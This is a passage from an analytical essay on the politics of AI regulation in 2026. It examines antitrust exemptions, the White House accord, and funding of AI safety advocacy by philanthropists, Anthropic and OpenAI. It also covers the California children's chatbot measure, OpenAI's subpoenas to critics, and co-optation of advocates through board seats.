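Sacks rejected the idea of a waiver, telling the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". But the consumers were suing over an agreement between competitors, so Sacks was urging the companies to take a legal risk while opposing the exemption that would remove it.

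Sacks preferred to rely on product liability, under which people harmed by a defective product can sue its maker. This avoids a fixed compliance cost, but it deters large companies more than small ones. A start-up with $50 million in assets cannot pay for $1 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to prevent damage beyond the first $50 million. A company worth hundreds of billions could have to pay for all of it.

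Critics on the other side of politics also opposed an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for one "a ruse" and proposed a structure for safety talks instead. But not every exemption would allow companies to agree on a slowdown. A bipartisan bill from Senators Banks and Schiff in July would have created a narrow exemption for developers that share information about threats, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Companies could have used it to warn one another about a new kind of attack, which harms competition much less than agreeing when to release products.

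Most antitrust specialists who have commented think the companies can manage without an exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of experts whether safety coordination needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One suggested that companies could request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it would object to a proposed plan. The same expert warned of a "long history" of industries using safety to justify standards that harmed competition. The Chamber did not attribute the answers to named experts or count them, so the report is better evidence of the arguments than of opinion across the profession. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise argues that companies have more room for joint safety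 work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

An antitrust exemption is the part of Amodei's plan closest to what Andreessen feared, because it would directly benefit the companies that wanted to coordinate. It may also be unnecessary. If Congress itself limited AI development, each company could obey the law without any agreement with its competitors.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration chose voluntary promises over a legal limit. On 29 September the president and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company would adopt "robust internal controls", work with an independent external auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to review the findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).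 Companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would consult the industry and then appoint someone to oversee it. Earlier that day he had promised not to support "guardrails" or other restrictions on AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

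The accord imposes nothing on companies that did not sign it, so it does not fit the theory that leading companies use safety rules to shut out rivals. Its signers might still benefit by persuading legislators that a binding law is unnecessary. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would keep a self-regulatory framework. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society told Rugaber and colleagues that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

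According to the accord, it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". An external auditor and a special board committee are largely fixed costs, so if Congress required them of every AI company, the law would favour the leaders unless it exempted small companies.

### What the advocates asked for

Four days after Amodei's September essay, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. They shared much of his alarm, citing the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers, and described the risks from advanced AI as "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential". But they wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set mandatory and enforceable standards. They also asked for compulsory independent audits and a federal law that would let states add stricter rules.

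The letter said AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety", and its signers came from both sides of the divide among AI advocates. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute signed, as did Consumer Reports and Public Citizen. Encode and the Secure AI Project, two of the sponsors of SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, also signed. So did Common Sense Media, OpenAI's partner on the California ballot measure.

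| Proposal in 2026 | Who would set the standards | Outside checks | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | Companies in democratic countries, with government support where needed | Evaluators working inside each company | Anthropic would start voluntarily; governments would require others to match its evaluators |
| Letter to the Senate, 16 September | Government | Independent evaluations and audits | Binding, with states free to go further |
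| White House accord, 29 September | Companies | An external auditor | Voluntary |
| Amodei's essay, 30 November | Legislators, following his five principles | Testing, auditing and embedded evaluators | Binding if enacted |

Amodei's position moved closer to the advocates' between September and November. He first described the second step of his plan as coordination between companies, but in November he summarised it as "democratic governments and industry" working together on the pace of AI. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that Amodei had warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. The letter may have influenced him, but so may the midterm elections, after which Democrats were due to take control of both chambers of Congress in January. It is not clear from the timing which mattered more.

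Advocates gave the companies some moral cover in 2026 by confirming that the danger was serious. They did not endorse standards made by the companies, and their letter did not ask for an antitrust exemption. Of the patterns Smith and Yandle described, this is closest to the one in which the two groups pursue overlapping goals independently. A politician could still quote the advocates' warnings and then pass a law written to suit the companies, but the letter would make that harder to defend because anyone could compare the law with what the advocates had requested.

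Preserving state powers, as the advocates demanded, could hurt small companies more than large ones. If five states each imposed different rules that cost $10 million to comply with, the total would equal 0.25% of revenue for the $20 billion company and 100% for the $50 million one. A single national rule would therefore help a start-up more than a leader, unless each state exempted small companies as California did. The advocates accepted this risk because Congress might otherwise replace strong state laws with a weaker federal standard.

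### Sincere beliefs and self-serving rules

Some critics claim that the executives do not believe their own warnings. Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026) rejects three versions of this charge as clearly false: that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful, to distract from present harms, or to win rules that exclude competitors.

Alexander first argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried. A 2024 survey covered 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and about 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Alexander also pointed to people who gave up money or jobs to raise the alarm. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later signed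 the letter to the Senate, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

Alexander's second argument was that executives had voiced these fears before they had companies to protect. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in the technology industry, he discussed the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in a recorded conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, when he worked at OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped that AI organisations would cooperate. That year he also hired a policy and ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI might build a coalition of AI developers to coordinate with an international body similar to NATO.

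Finally, Alexander thought such a plot would be "incredibly dumb", and events in September gave him some support. After the executives called for restraint, markets fell, consumers sued and senators gained new arguments for stricter laws. A company that only wanted to impress investors could have found a safer way to do so.

This is good evidence that Amodei did not invent his concern to help Anthropic, but much weaker evidence about the rules he now proposes. The survey shows that many independent researchers take the danger seriously, but people who support more safety research may not support an antitrust exemption or any particular system of audits. Although Amodei has long been interested in cooperation, the details of a plan can still reflect what suits his company today.

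An honest executive can come to favor self-serving rules without noticing. Anthropic's leaders know their own safety methods best and presumably chose them because they thought they worked. Those methods will therefore seem sensible to them as legal requirements, while a rule that would disrupt the company may seem impractical. Karpf accepted that Amodei believes what he writes and has a conscience, but still thought it a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation. In Yandle's terms, Alexander shows that Amodei is a Baptist, but a Baptist may also profit from the rules he supports.

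### Whether legislators should discount the demand

A safety rule might be worth having even if the leading companies would gain from it, their rivals would pay more, and advocates' support would make the companies look less self-interested. Suppose a rule costs five AI developers $10 million each and weakens competition enough to cost customers another $200 million, for a total of $250 million a year. Without the rule, suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage, an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If the rule halves that chance, it saves $500 million a year and leaves the public $250 million better off. If it reduces the chance by only a tenth, it saves $100 million and leaves the public $150 million worse off. The leading company could make the same profit in both cases, so a legislator cannot use that profit to judge whether the rule is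 worth having.

A legislator can reasonably discount a company's endorsement of a bill when the company expects to benefit from it. In the earlier example, such an endorsement raised the legislator's estimate that a bill was good from 50% to only about 55%. Ignoring the endorsement would return the estimate to 50%. To go below 50%, the legislator would need a reason to think that such companies support bad bills more often than good ones. That might be true of bills that grant a broad antitrust exemption, but it is harder to believe of bills that require independent audits.

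The same caution should apply to people who oppose the rules. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups that might face less competition from the leading companies if regulation were lighter for small ones, or might have lower costs if there were no regulation. Companies that use cheap open models would lose money if a law restricted those models. Alexander noted that Yann LeCun, who won computing's Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio but does not share their fears, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. A financial interest does not show that the opponents are wrong, and most arguments on both sides of AI regulation come from people who have one.

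Yandle's surtax suggests a more useful response: looking for a rule that would provide the same protection with less private gain. Legislators could set limits on AI development themselves instead of letting competitors negotiate them, and could exempt companies too small to afford compliance. Legislators have fewer options with open models. If a model is too dangerous to release openly, any rule that prevents its developer from doing so will also send some customers to closed developers.

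## Money from philanthropists and companies

Advocacy groups sell very little, so they depend on outside funding. In AI safety, this often comes from philanthropists who made their fortunes in technology, and sometimes from companies that the groups' proposals would regulate. Opponents cite such funding as proof that an advocate is speaking for someone else. To check this, an observer has to find out whether the money changed what the advocate says or does.

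### Four effects of funding

Selection occurs when a donor supports groups that already agree with it, so that they grow while groups with other views stay small.

Self-censorship occurs when a group softens or drops a criticism because it fears losing a grant, whether or not the donor has asked it to. It is hard to detect because an unwritten report leaves no trace. One sign would be that a group criticises its donor's competitors more readily than it criticises the donor for the same conduct.

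If most groups working on a subject rely on one donor, they will tend to study the questions that donor considers important. They will also run short of money at the same time if the donor loses interest or goes bankrupt.

Guilt by association occurs when an audience distrusts a group because of who funds it. The group loses legitimacy even if the money had no effect on its views.

### Corporate gifts and comments to regulators

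The best measurements of the first two effects come from other industries. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) studied what happened after large American companies gave money to non-profits. They matched grants from the charitable foundations of companies that had appeared in the Fortune 500 or S&P 500 with comments that organisations submitted on proposed federal rules between 2003 and 2016. Their sample included 892 companies and about 11,000 non-profits that had commented at least once.

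The economists first looked at whether a company and a non-profit commented on the same rules. Companies tend to give to non-profits in their own field, and a drug company and a health charity might both comment on health rules without any gift, so the economists compared each pair with itself in other years. A gift in the same year or the year before was associated with a 76% higher chance that both would comment on the same rule. The figure fell to 46% after adjusting for how active each organisation was in each year. Even so, the chance remained small. A typical pair had a 0.175% chance of commenting on the same rule in a given year, and the gift added roughly 0.1 percentage points. In the strictest comparison, gifts made the year after a comment showed no such link.

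The economists then used software to compare the wording of the comments. After a gift, a non-profit's comments were more like its donor's, by 3% to 6% of a standard deviation depending on the comparison. This shift is small, and it was only marginally significant in the stricter comparisons. They also found that when a company's recent grantee had commented on the same rule, the agency's explanation of its final decision was closer to the company's own comment.

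Bertrand and colleagues offer two interpretations. Companies may be paying non-profits to say things they would not otherwise have said, or they may be giving money to non-profits that happen to agree with them on an upcoming rule, which helps those groups afford to comment. In one of their examples, Bank of America gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, which campaigns for poorer families to have access to mortgages. The next year both opposed a federal rule that would have encouraged large down payments. The institute had an obvious reason of its own to oppose the rule, and the economists do not accuse it of deception. A $1 million gift from Coca-Cola's foundation to an association of children's dentists looks worse. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the donation it began to describe the scientific evidence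 as "unclear".

A company can mislead a regulator by choosing which non-profit to fund, even if every non-profit is sincere. Suppose ten non-profits independently form a view of a rule that a company wants. Each has a 60% chance of favouring the rule if it is good for the public and a 30% chance if it is bad. A regulator who starts at 50% and hears support from one of them, picked at random, should raise the estimate that the rule is good to 67%. Now suppose the company looks for a non-profit that already agrees with it and pays for that group to comment. It will find at least one among the ten more than 99.9% of the time if the rule is good and 97% of the time if it is bad. The regulator's estimate should then rise only to 51%, but a regulator who does not know about the payment will still raise it to 67%.

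The study cannot show which interpretation is right in general, because companies chose when to give and to whom. A company might donate just as an issue arises on which it and the recipient agree. The economists could not trace gifts that companies make directly or gifts from their executives, so the data leave these out. They expect that a company with something to hide would use those routes. The most disputed AI gifts fall into these missing categories, so *Hall of Mirrors* provides a reason to examine them but no evidence of their effects.

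Most corporate charitable giving is probably not meant to influence policy. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* that 6.3% of it may be politically motivated. That share was still two and a half times what companies gave each year through their political action committees.

### The philanthropists

Advocates who want to avoid corporate money have mostly turned to a few rich individuals. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, still distributes money largely from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype, co-founded both CSER in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, and has given to many smaller groups through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who created Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth more than $600 million at the time.

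Some of these donors also invested in the industry. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it. Such a donor gains when Anthropic's value rises and could lose money if a strict law reduced it. A group that depends on the donor's funding might hesitate to propose such a law.

The Future of Life Institute's record counts against a simple version of this worry. It called for a pause in training the most powerful models in 2023 and a ban on superintelligence in 2025, and either would have hurt Anthropic. Tallinn signed the 2023 letter. But the institute had Buterin's money and did not depend on winning another grant. A small group that has to apply to the same funder every year is less free to take such positions, and fewer people would notice if it stayed silent.

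The conflict may grow. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That wealth has been much easier to spend since the company's share offering in November, and some of it will probably go to AI safety groups. Those groups would then depend on donors whose remaining wealth is in a company the groups may need to criticise.

### Policy fellows in Washington

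In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding AI specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told him that these specialists could draw lawmakers' attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as bias. They also feared licensing rules that would favour the leading developers, and pointed to Open Philanthropy's connections with OpenAI and Anthropic.

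Horizon replied that it did not promote particular policies. Scientific societies had paid for similar fellows in Congress since the 1970s. Lawmakers who were about to write rules on AI also had few staff who understood it.

A fellowship like Horizon's can help an office that lacks expertise and still bias the advice it receives, if the programme attracts people who share the funder's view of which risks matter most. This selection effect doesn't depend on anyone instructing the fellows, so evidence that Horizon never told a fellow what to recommend would not rule it out. To detect it, a researcher would have to compare the views of the people Horizon placed with those of similarly qualified specialists it did not place. The Politico report established who paid for the posts but did not identify a rule that a fellow had changed.

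### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became one of the largest donors to AI safety within a few months of launching the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. His companies also invested about $500 million in Anthropic. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

The Future Fund's staff resigned as the FTX exchange failed and warned that they would probably be unable to pay many of the grants they had promised. Groups that had already been paid also risked losing the money, because a bankrupt company's administrators can try to recover gifts for its creditors. FTX's lawyers later sought records from the Center for AI Safety about $6.5 million it had received.

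This case shows how damaging relying on one funder can be, and guilt by association made the damage worse. Recipients had to explain their ties to a man accused of stealing his customers' money, although few of them could have known about the alleged theft. They would have faced these problems even if Bankman-Fried had never influenced what anyone said about AI. A group that got a quarter of its budget from him would have suffered much less than one that got all of it from him, however independent both had been.

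He had also shown that heavy election spending can fail. In the spring of 2022, a super PAC he funded spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a researcher on AI and pandemics, in a Democratic primary for a seat in Oregon. Flynn lost by a wide margin.

### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

On 12 February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, saying it did not "want to sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy. The group is a 501(c)(4), an American non-profit that may lobby and do limited election work, usually without naming its donors. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, had founded it the year before. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) reported that it had ties to one Democratic and one Republican super PAC. The group wanted more transparency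 from AI companies and controls on exports of AI chips, and it opposed pre-emption of state laws unless Congress passed a strong federal standard.

Anthropic barred the group from using its $20 million gift to influence federal elections, as Transformer reported in *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. About two months earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic would spend the money "to back U.S. political candidates who support regulating the AI industry". Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with laws that prohibit government contractors from making political contributions. Anthropic may therefore have imposed the restriction as much out of legal caution as on principle.

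For those two months, neither organisation corrected a mistake that helped them both. Transformer argued that the apparent backing of a very rich company made Public First Action look like a match for Leading the Future. That might have attracted other donors and reassured politicians that they could support strict rules without losing their seats. At the time, the group's affiliated super PACs had reported spending only $3.48 million. Anthropic's announcement was vague about elections but did say that the money would support public education about AI, so the company's failure to correct the mistake misled readers more than the announcement did.

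The super PACs' spending should not be counted as Anthropic's, but a restricted gift can still affect elections indirectly. Under the usual reading of the tax rules, a 501(c)(4) must keep election work below half of its spending. A group that spends $20 million on public education may therefore spend almost $20 million of other people's money on elections. A gift for education raises that limit, although nobody has shown that Public First Action made use of this. Education and election work can also be hard to tell apart. Transformer described an advertisement in which the group said New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked voters to call him. Because the group did not tell them how to vote, the advertisement might not have counted as election work.

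By the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in ten days. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group's organisers attributed the surge to a backlash against super PACs that attacked supporters of regulation. Anthropic's gift was then about a quarter of the total. On 21 July Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and said that neither gift could be used to influence any federal, state or local election. If the group had raised nothing else since June, the company's share would have risen to about 40%.

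Such a large share gives Public First Action an incentive to censor itself, since it could lose funding if it attacked Anthropic. There is little sign that the gift changed the group's policies, which it had adopted before the money arrived and which resembled the company's own. Anthropic probably chose the group because of those policies, and would have been much less likely to fund one that wanted to halt AI development.

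### Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, on the other side, said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its donors included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity. The network could spend this money directly on elections. The cryptocurrency industry had given the network's backers an encouraging precedent. It spent heavily on the 2024 elections, and in 2025 Congress passed a law it wanted on stablecoins, a kind of digital currency.

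*OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI employees' political donations aligned them with Anthropic, a direct competitor. Some employees donated to elect the kind of candidate that Brockman was donating to defeat.

The two camps opposed each other in the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Outside groups spent about $19 million supporting Bores and about $8 million opposing him. The total of about $27 million exceeds the $21.3 million that the Leading the Future and Public First networks spent on the race, presumably because other groups also spent money on it. The winner disavowed both camps.

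Voters may have punished the spending itself. An advocate of rules to limit the power of technology companies is in an awkward position when technology money pays for the advertisements. Supporters of Bores could reply that Leading the Future attacked first and they had to respond. Both could be true, and the result of a single primary with several candidates is not enough to determine how many votes either effect was worth.

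Money did not decide the general election in November either, when AI super PACs lost the race they had spent the most on, in South Carolina. But election results may understate the effect of such money, because a legislator who sees a colleague face millions of dollars in hostile advertising may quietly drop an AI bill.

### The California children's measure

In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their rival ballot measures into a joint text. The partnership surprised people who had followed their earlier dispute. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a bill on children's chatbots that Common Sense Media co-sponsored, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

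The joint text left out at least three parts of Common Sense Media's original. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported that the joint text removed a private right of action, which lets people sue a company themselves, and relied on the state attorney general and financial penalties instead. CalMatters reported that it also dropped a ban on smartphones for school students and a ban on children using chatbots capable of erotic conversation.

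OpenAI had an obvious interest in two of these changes. Families were already suing it over harm to teenagers. And in October 2025 Altman had said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults who verified their age, so the original text might have barred children from ChatGPT altogether. The smartphone ban hardly affected OpenAI, and Common Sense Media may have dropped it to make the measure easier to pass. Neither partner has published a record of which side asked for each change. The changes are consistent with OpenAI having steered its partner, but also with an ordinary compromise in which each side gave something up.

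Common Sense Media kept much of what it wanted in the measure, which would have required companies to estimate users' ages, protect children from content that promotes self-harm, and submit to independent audits. It would also have banned advertising targeted at children.

LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* described the objections of the two groups that wrote to lawmakers. They said the measure covered only "severe harms", which left out emotional distress that a companion chatbot might cause, and that it would exempt AI companies from stronger protections already in California law. John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy also objected that later changes would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature. This would make the rules harder to update as the technology changed.

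Bennett also criticised Common Sense Media's chief executive, Jim Steyer, for negotiating alone with OpenAI and leaving out the groups that had been working with him on legislation. Bennett could not understand why an advocate would begin with a compromise, since campaigners usually start with a very strong proposal and bargain down from it in the legislature. In March the Electronic Privacy Information Center and other groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. In their letter, quoted in EPIC (2026), they noted that at least seven families had sued over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT, and concluded that "a company with this record does not get to write the rules".

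The partners defended the alliance on practical grounds. Steyer said he would use any political tool available to get most of what he wanted for children. Common Sense Media repeated to KQED its claim that the measure would be the strongest of its kind in the country, but did not answer the letter's specific objections. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the partnership greatly appealed to the company. Steyer had a serious argument, because his previous bill had ended in a veto and OpenAI could have paid for a campaign against his measure. Passing two-thirds of a strong proposal would help children more than passing none of it, though this argument is weaker if the missing third is the part that lets families sue.

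### A coalition with one funder

OpenAI pledged $10 million to a committee called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which had no other funder as of April 2026. The company disclosed its sponsorship to the state in its *Statement of Members* (2026), which a vice president signed on 22 January and which includes "sponsored by OpenAI" in the committee's name.

On 1 April the San Francisco Standard reported that organisers at several child safety non-profits had not known about OpenAI's role when the coalition emailed them in March to ask for their endorsement of its policy priorities. The Standard called those priorities "vague but fairly uncontroversial". Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that at least two groups withdrew when they found out. One organiser told the Standard that it was "a very grimy feeling" and that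 the emails were "pretty misleading", but stopped short of calling them lies. Fairplay's Josh Golin had discovered the connection beforehand and declined to join.

Wilkins calls the coalition a front group, and Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily* describes the funding as secret. "Secret" is too strong, because anyone who looked up the committee's state filing would have seen the company's name. But small charities don't usually search campaign finance records when they get a friendly email about child safety. The organisers could have named the sponsor in the first line, and the groups that left would never have joined.

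This case differs from the gifts in *Hall of Mirrors* because OpenAI asked the groups for endorsements, and the reports do not say that it paid them. The effect on a legislator could still be much the same, because a list of children's charities looks like many separate judgments even though one company chose the proposals and then looked for groups that would agree. The legislator should treat the list much like the comment from the non-profit that the company picked out of ten.

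It also shows how guilt by association can spread. The groups that endorsed the priorities withdrew because of who had asked them to endorse, not because the position embarrassed them. The priorities lost support that they might have kept if the list had been openly sponsored.

### How the California dispute ended

After Common Sense Media met its critics in February, the partners put the ballot measure on hold and turned to the legislature. On 28 August OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1119, a children's chatbot bill. One of its authors, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had written the bill that Newsom vetoed the year before. OpenAI presented SB 1119 as building on its "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act". Many of the provisions it praised had been in the partners' ballot measure, including age checks, independent audits, protection from harmful content and limits on targeted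 advertising.

On 10 September Newsom signed a set of laws on children's use of social media and chatbots, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). California therefore made its rules through the legislature rather than through a ballot measure that two organisations had negotiated in private. Legislators can amend these laws by an ordinary majority, which answers Bennett's objection about the two-thirds vote.

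Common Sense Media can argue that the alliance worked anyway. OpenAI fought a children's chatbot bill in 2025 but asked the governor to sign one in 2026, and the threat of a ballot measure may have made legislators act faster. The critics can argue that they saved the policy from the alliance. The alliance and its critics probably both contributed, as did the lawsuits, which gave OpenAI its own reasons to change position. By then, endorsing the bill did not require OpenAI to give up much. The company told Newsom that it already gave teenagers a separate version of ChatGPT with stronger protections and parental controls, and it welcomed the bill's preservation of responsible uses of the chatbot's memory.

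### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI accused advocates of concealing their funding. In 2025 Musk was suing the company over its plan to restructure, which several non-profits also opposed. OpenAI's lawyers used the lawsuit to subpoena documents from at least seven non-profits, including Encode, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. In *OpenAI #14*, the blogger thezvi repeated a complaint that OpenAI had emphasised its non-profit status in a letter about SB 53 while trying to become a for-profit company.

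Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas in October 2025. He said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and that it was reasonable to ask who was funding the organisations when several of them joined a competitor's campaign. The question was fair, because Musk owned a rival developer and had paid for the Future of Life Institute's first research grants in 2015. If he had been secretly funding OpenAI's critics, legislators would have wanted to know, just as the children's groups wanted to know about OpenAI.

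But the demands went well beyond funding. Nathan Calvin, by then Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. At the time, Encode was campaigning for SB 53 and OpenAI was trying to change the bill. A small non-profit has to pay lawyers to answer such a demand, and may hesitate to criticise the company again. That is also self-censorship, though the pressure comes from legal bills rather than the loss of a grant. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn’t seem great".

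Encode and the Midas Project both replied that Musk did not fund them. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI could have found that out by asking. Calvin said he might have accepted the subpoena as a good-faith request if it had been limited to Encode's funders and its contacts with Musk. He said Encode had no such contacts to disclose.

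## Board seats, staff moves and access to models

OpenAI has subpoenaed some safety advocates and given others seats on its board. A board seat may give an advocate a say in which models the company releases. It may also make the advocate more hesitant to criticise the company and lead the public to trust it more readily. Critics of such appointments call them co-optation, a concept the sociologist Philip Selznick developed in his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency in the American South.

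### What Selznick found in the Tennessee Valley

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods, generate cheap electricity and develop one of the poorest parts of the United States. The agency had powerful enemies, including private electricity companies, so its leaders promised to work through existing institutions in the valley. *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Selznick's study of the agency, defined co-optation as a process in which an organisation protects itself by absorbing outsiders into its leadership or policymaking.

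The TVA shared real power with the state agricultural colleges, which ran its farm programme. The colleges had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mostly represented better-off farmers, and these allies defended the TVA in Washington. In return, the agency sided with the colleges against other federal agencies that were trying to help poorer farmers. It also gave up a policy of keeping a wide strip of land around its reservoirs in public ownership. Selznick called this informal co-optation, since neither side could openly admit the bargain.

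In formal co-optation, an organisation shares responsibility for the use of power but keeps the power itself. The TVA encouraged local farmers to set up voluntary associations, which helped carry out programmes that officials had already designed. The agency could then cite the farmers' participation as evidence of local consent.

In Selznick's account, the TVA's strong partners changed the agency, while the weak ones mainly lent it their names. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the same events, gives another explanation of the agency's development, based on political conflict and domination. But Selznick's distinction between strong and weak partners is useful for judging an advocate's position inside an AI company, because it depends on whether the advocate can stop the company from doing something its leaders want to do.

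### The case for working inside

Insiders can see unreleased models, failed tests and launch schedules, while outsiders depend on what the company chooses to publish. Insiders are also present when the company makes decisions. It may decide within days whether to release a model, and outsiders may only learn afterwards that there was a decision to make.

Safety advocates who work at AI companies can also establish practices that spread. Safety staff wrote the developers' first voluntary safety plans, and SB 53 later required every large developer to have one. Without employees who worried about catastrophe, legislators would have had fewer existing plans to draw on.

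Supporters of this approach do not think every advocate should take it. When the safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026, one reader of his announcement suggested that some thoughtful people should join powerful institutions and give up their public voice, while others stayed independent and spoke freely. Another reader asked why everyone accepted that a person had to choose between the two.

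### The case against

An insider who criticizes the company may lose the access that made the position worthwhile, and that risk can discourage criticism. Friendship can have the same effect without any threat, as in the cultural capture of bank regulators.

Employees who own shares in their company have more money to lose by speaking up. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion in shares, or about $44 million each on average, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). If the total includes the seven co-founders, whose stakes are worth more than $20 billion each, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million. Employees other than the founders could sell only up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day, so most of their new wealth still depended on the share price.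 Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the share price would react to safety decisions that hurt profits. An employee who argues for delaying a model may therefore be arguing for a decision that would lose them a lot of money.

Companies have also used exit agreements to stop former employees from criticising them. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it. In July 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained similar promises, and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

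Advocates also lend the company their reputations. When Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, joined OpenAI's board in 2021, OpenAI (2021) presented her appointment as advancing "our dedication to the safe and responsible deployment of technology". The company got this benefit as soon as it announced the appointment, before she had influenced any of its decisions.

Each side's account predicts different evidence:

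| Question | Sign of real influence | Sign of co-optation |
|---|---|---|
| What happened when the insider objected? | The company delayed or changed something it wanted to do | It went ahead, or the insider never objected |
| Who can end the arrangement? | Someone other than the managers under scrutiny | Those managers |
| How does the insider talk about the company? | As critically as about its rivals | More mildly than before, or than about its rivals |
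| What can outsiders check? | Votes, documents or test results | Only the company's praise for the insider |

Company directors and employees usually have to keep internal discussions confidential, so an insider who quietly prevents a dangerous launch leaves the same public record as one who does nothing. Outsiders can more easily see when a critic who joins a company stops criticizing it in public.

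### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant of $30 million was a lot of money for OpenAI at the time, and it came with a board seat for Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI's new for-profit arm. Karnofsky still had a vote, but OpenAI could now grow without Open Philanthropy's support, so any influence that depended on its money would have mostly disappeared.

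Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, when Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, co-founded Anthropic, where he later took a job. Little of what he did at OpenAI is public. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for several months because it feared misuse, which fits Open Philanthropy's view that developers should not publish everything. But OpenAI's own safety staff also favoured caution, so the episode is weak evidence that his board seat influenced the decision.

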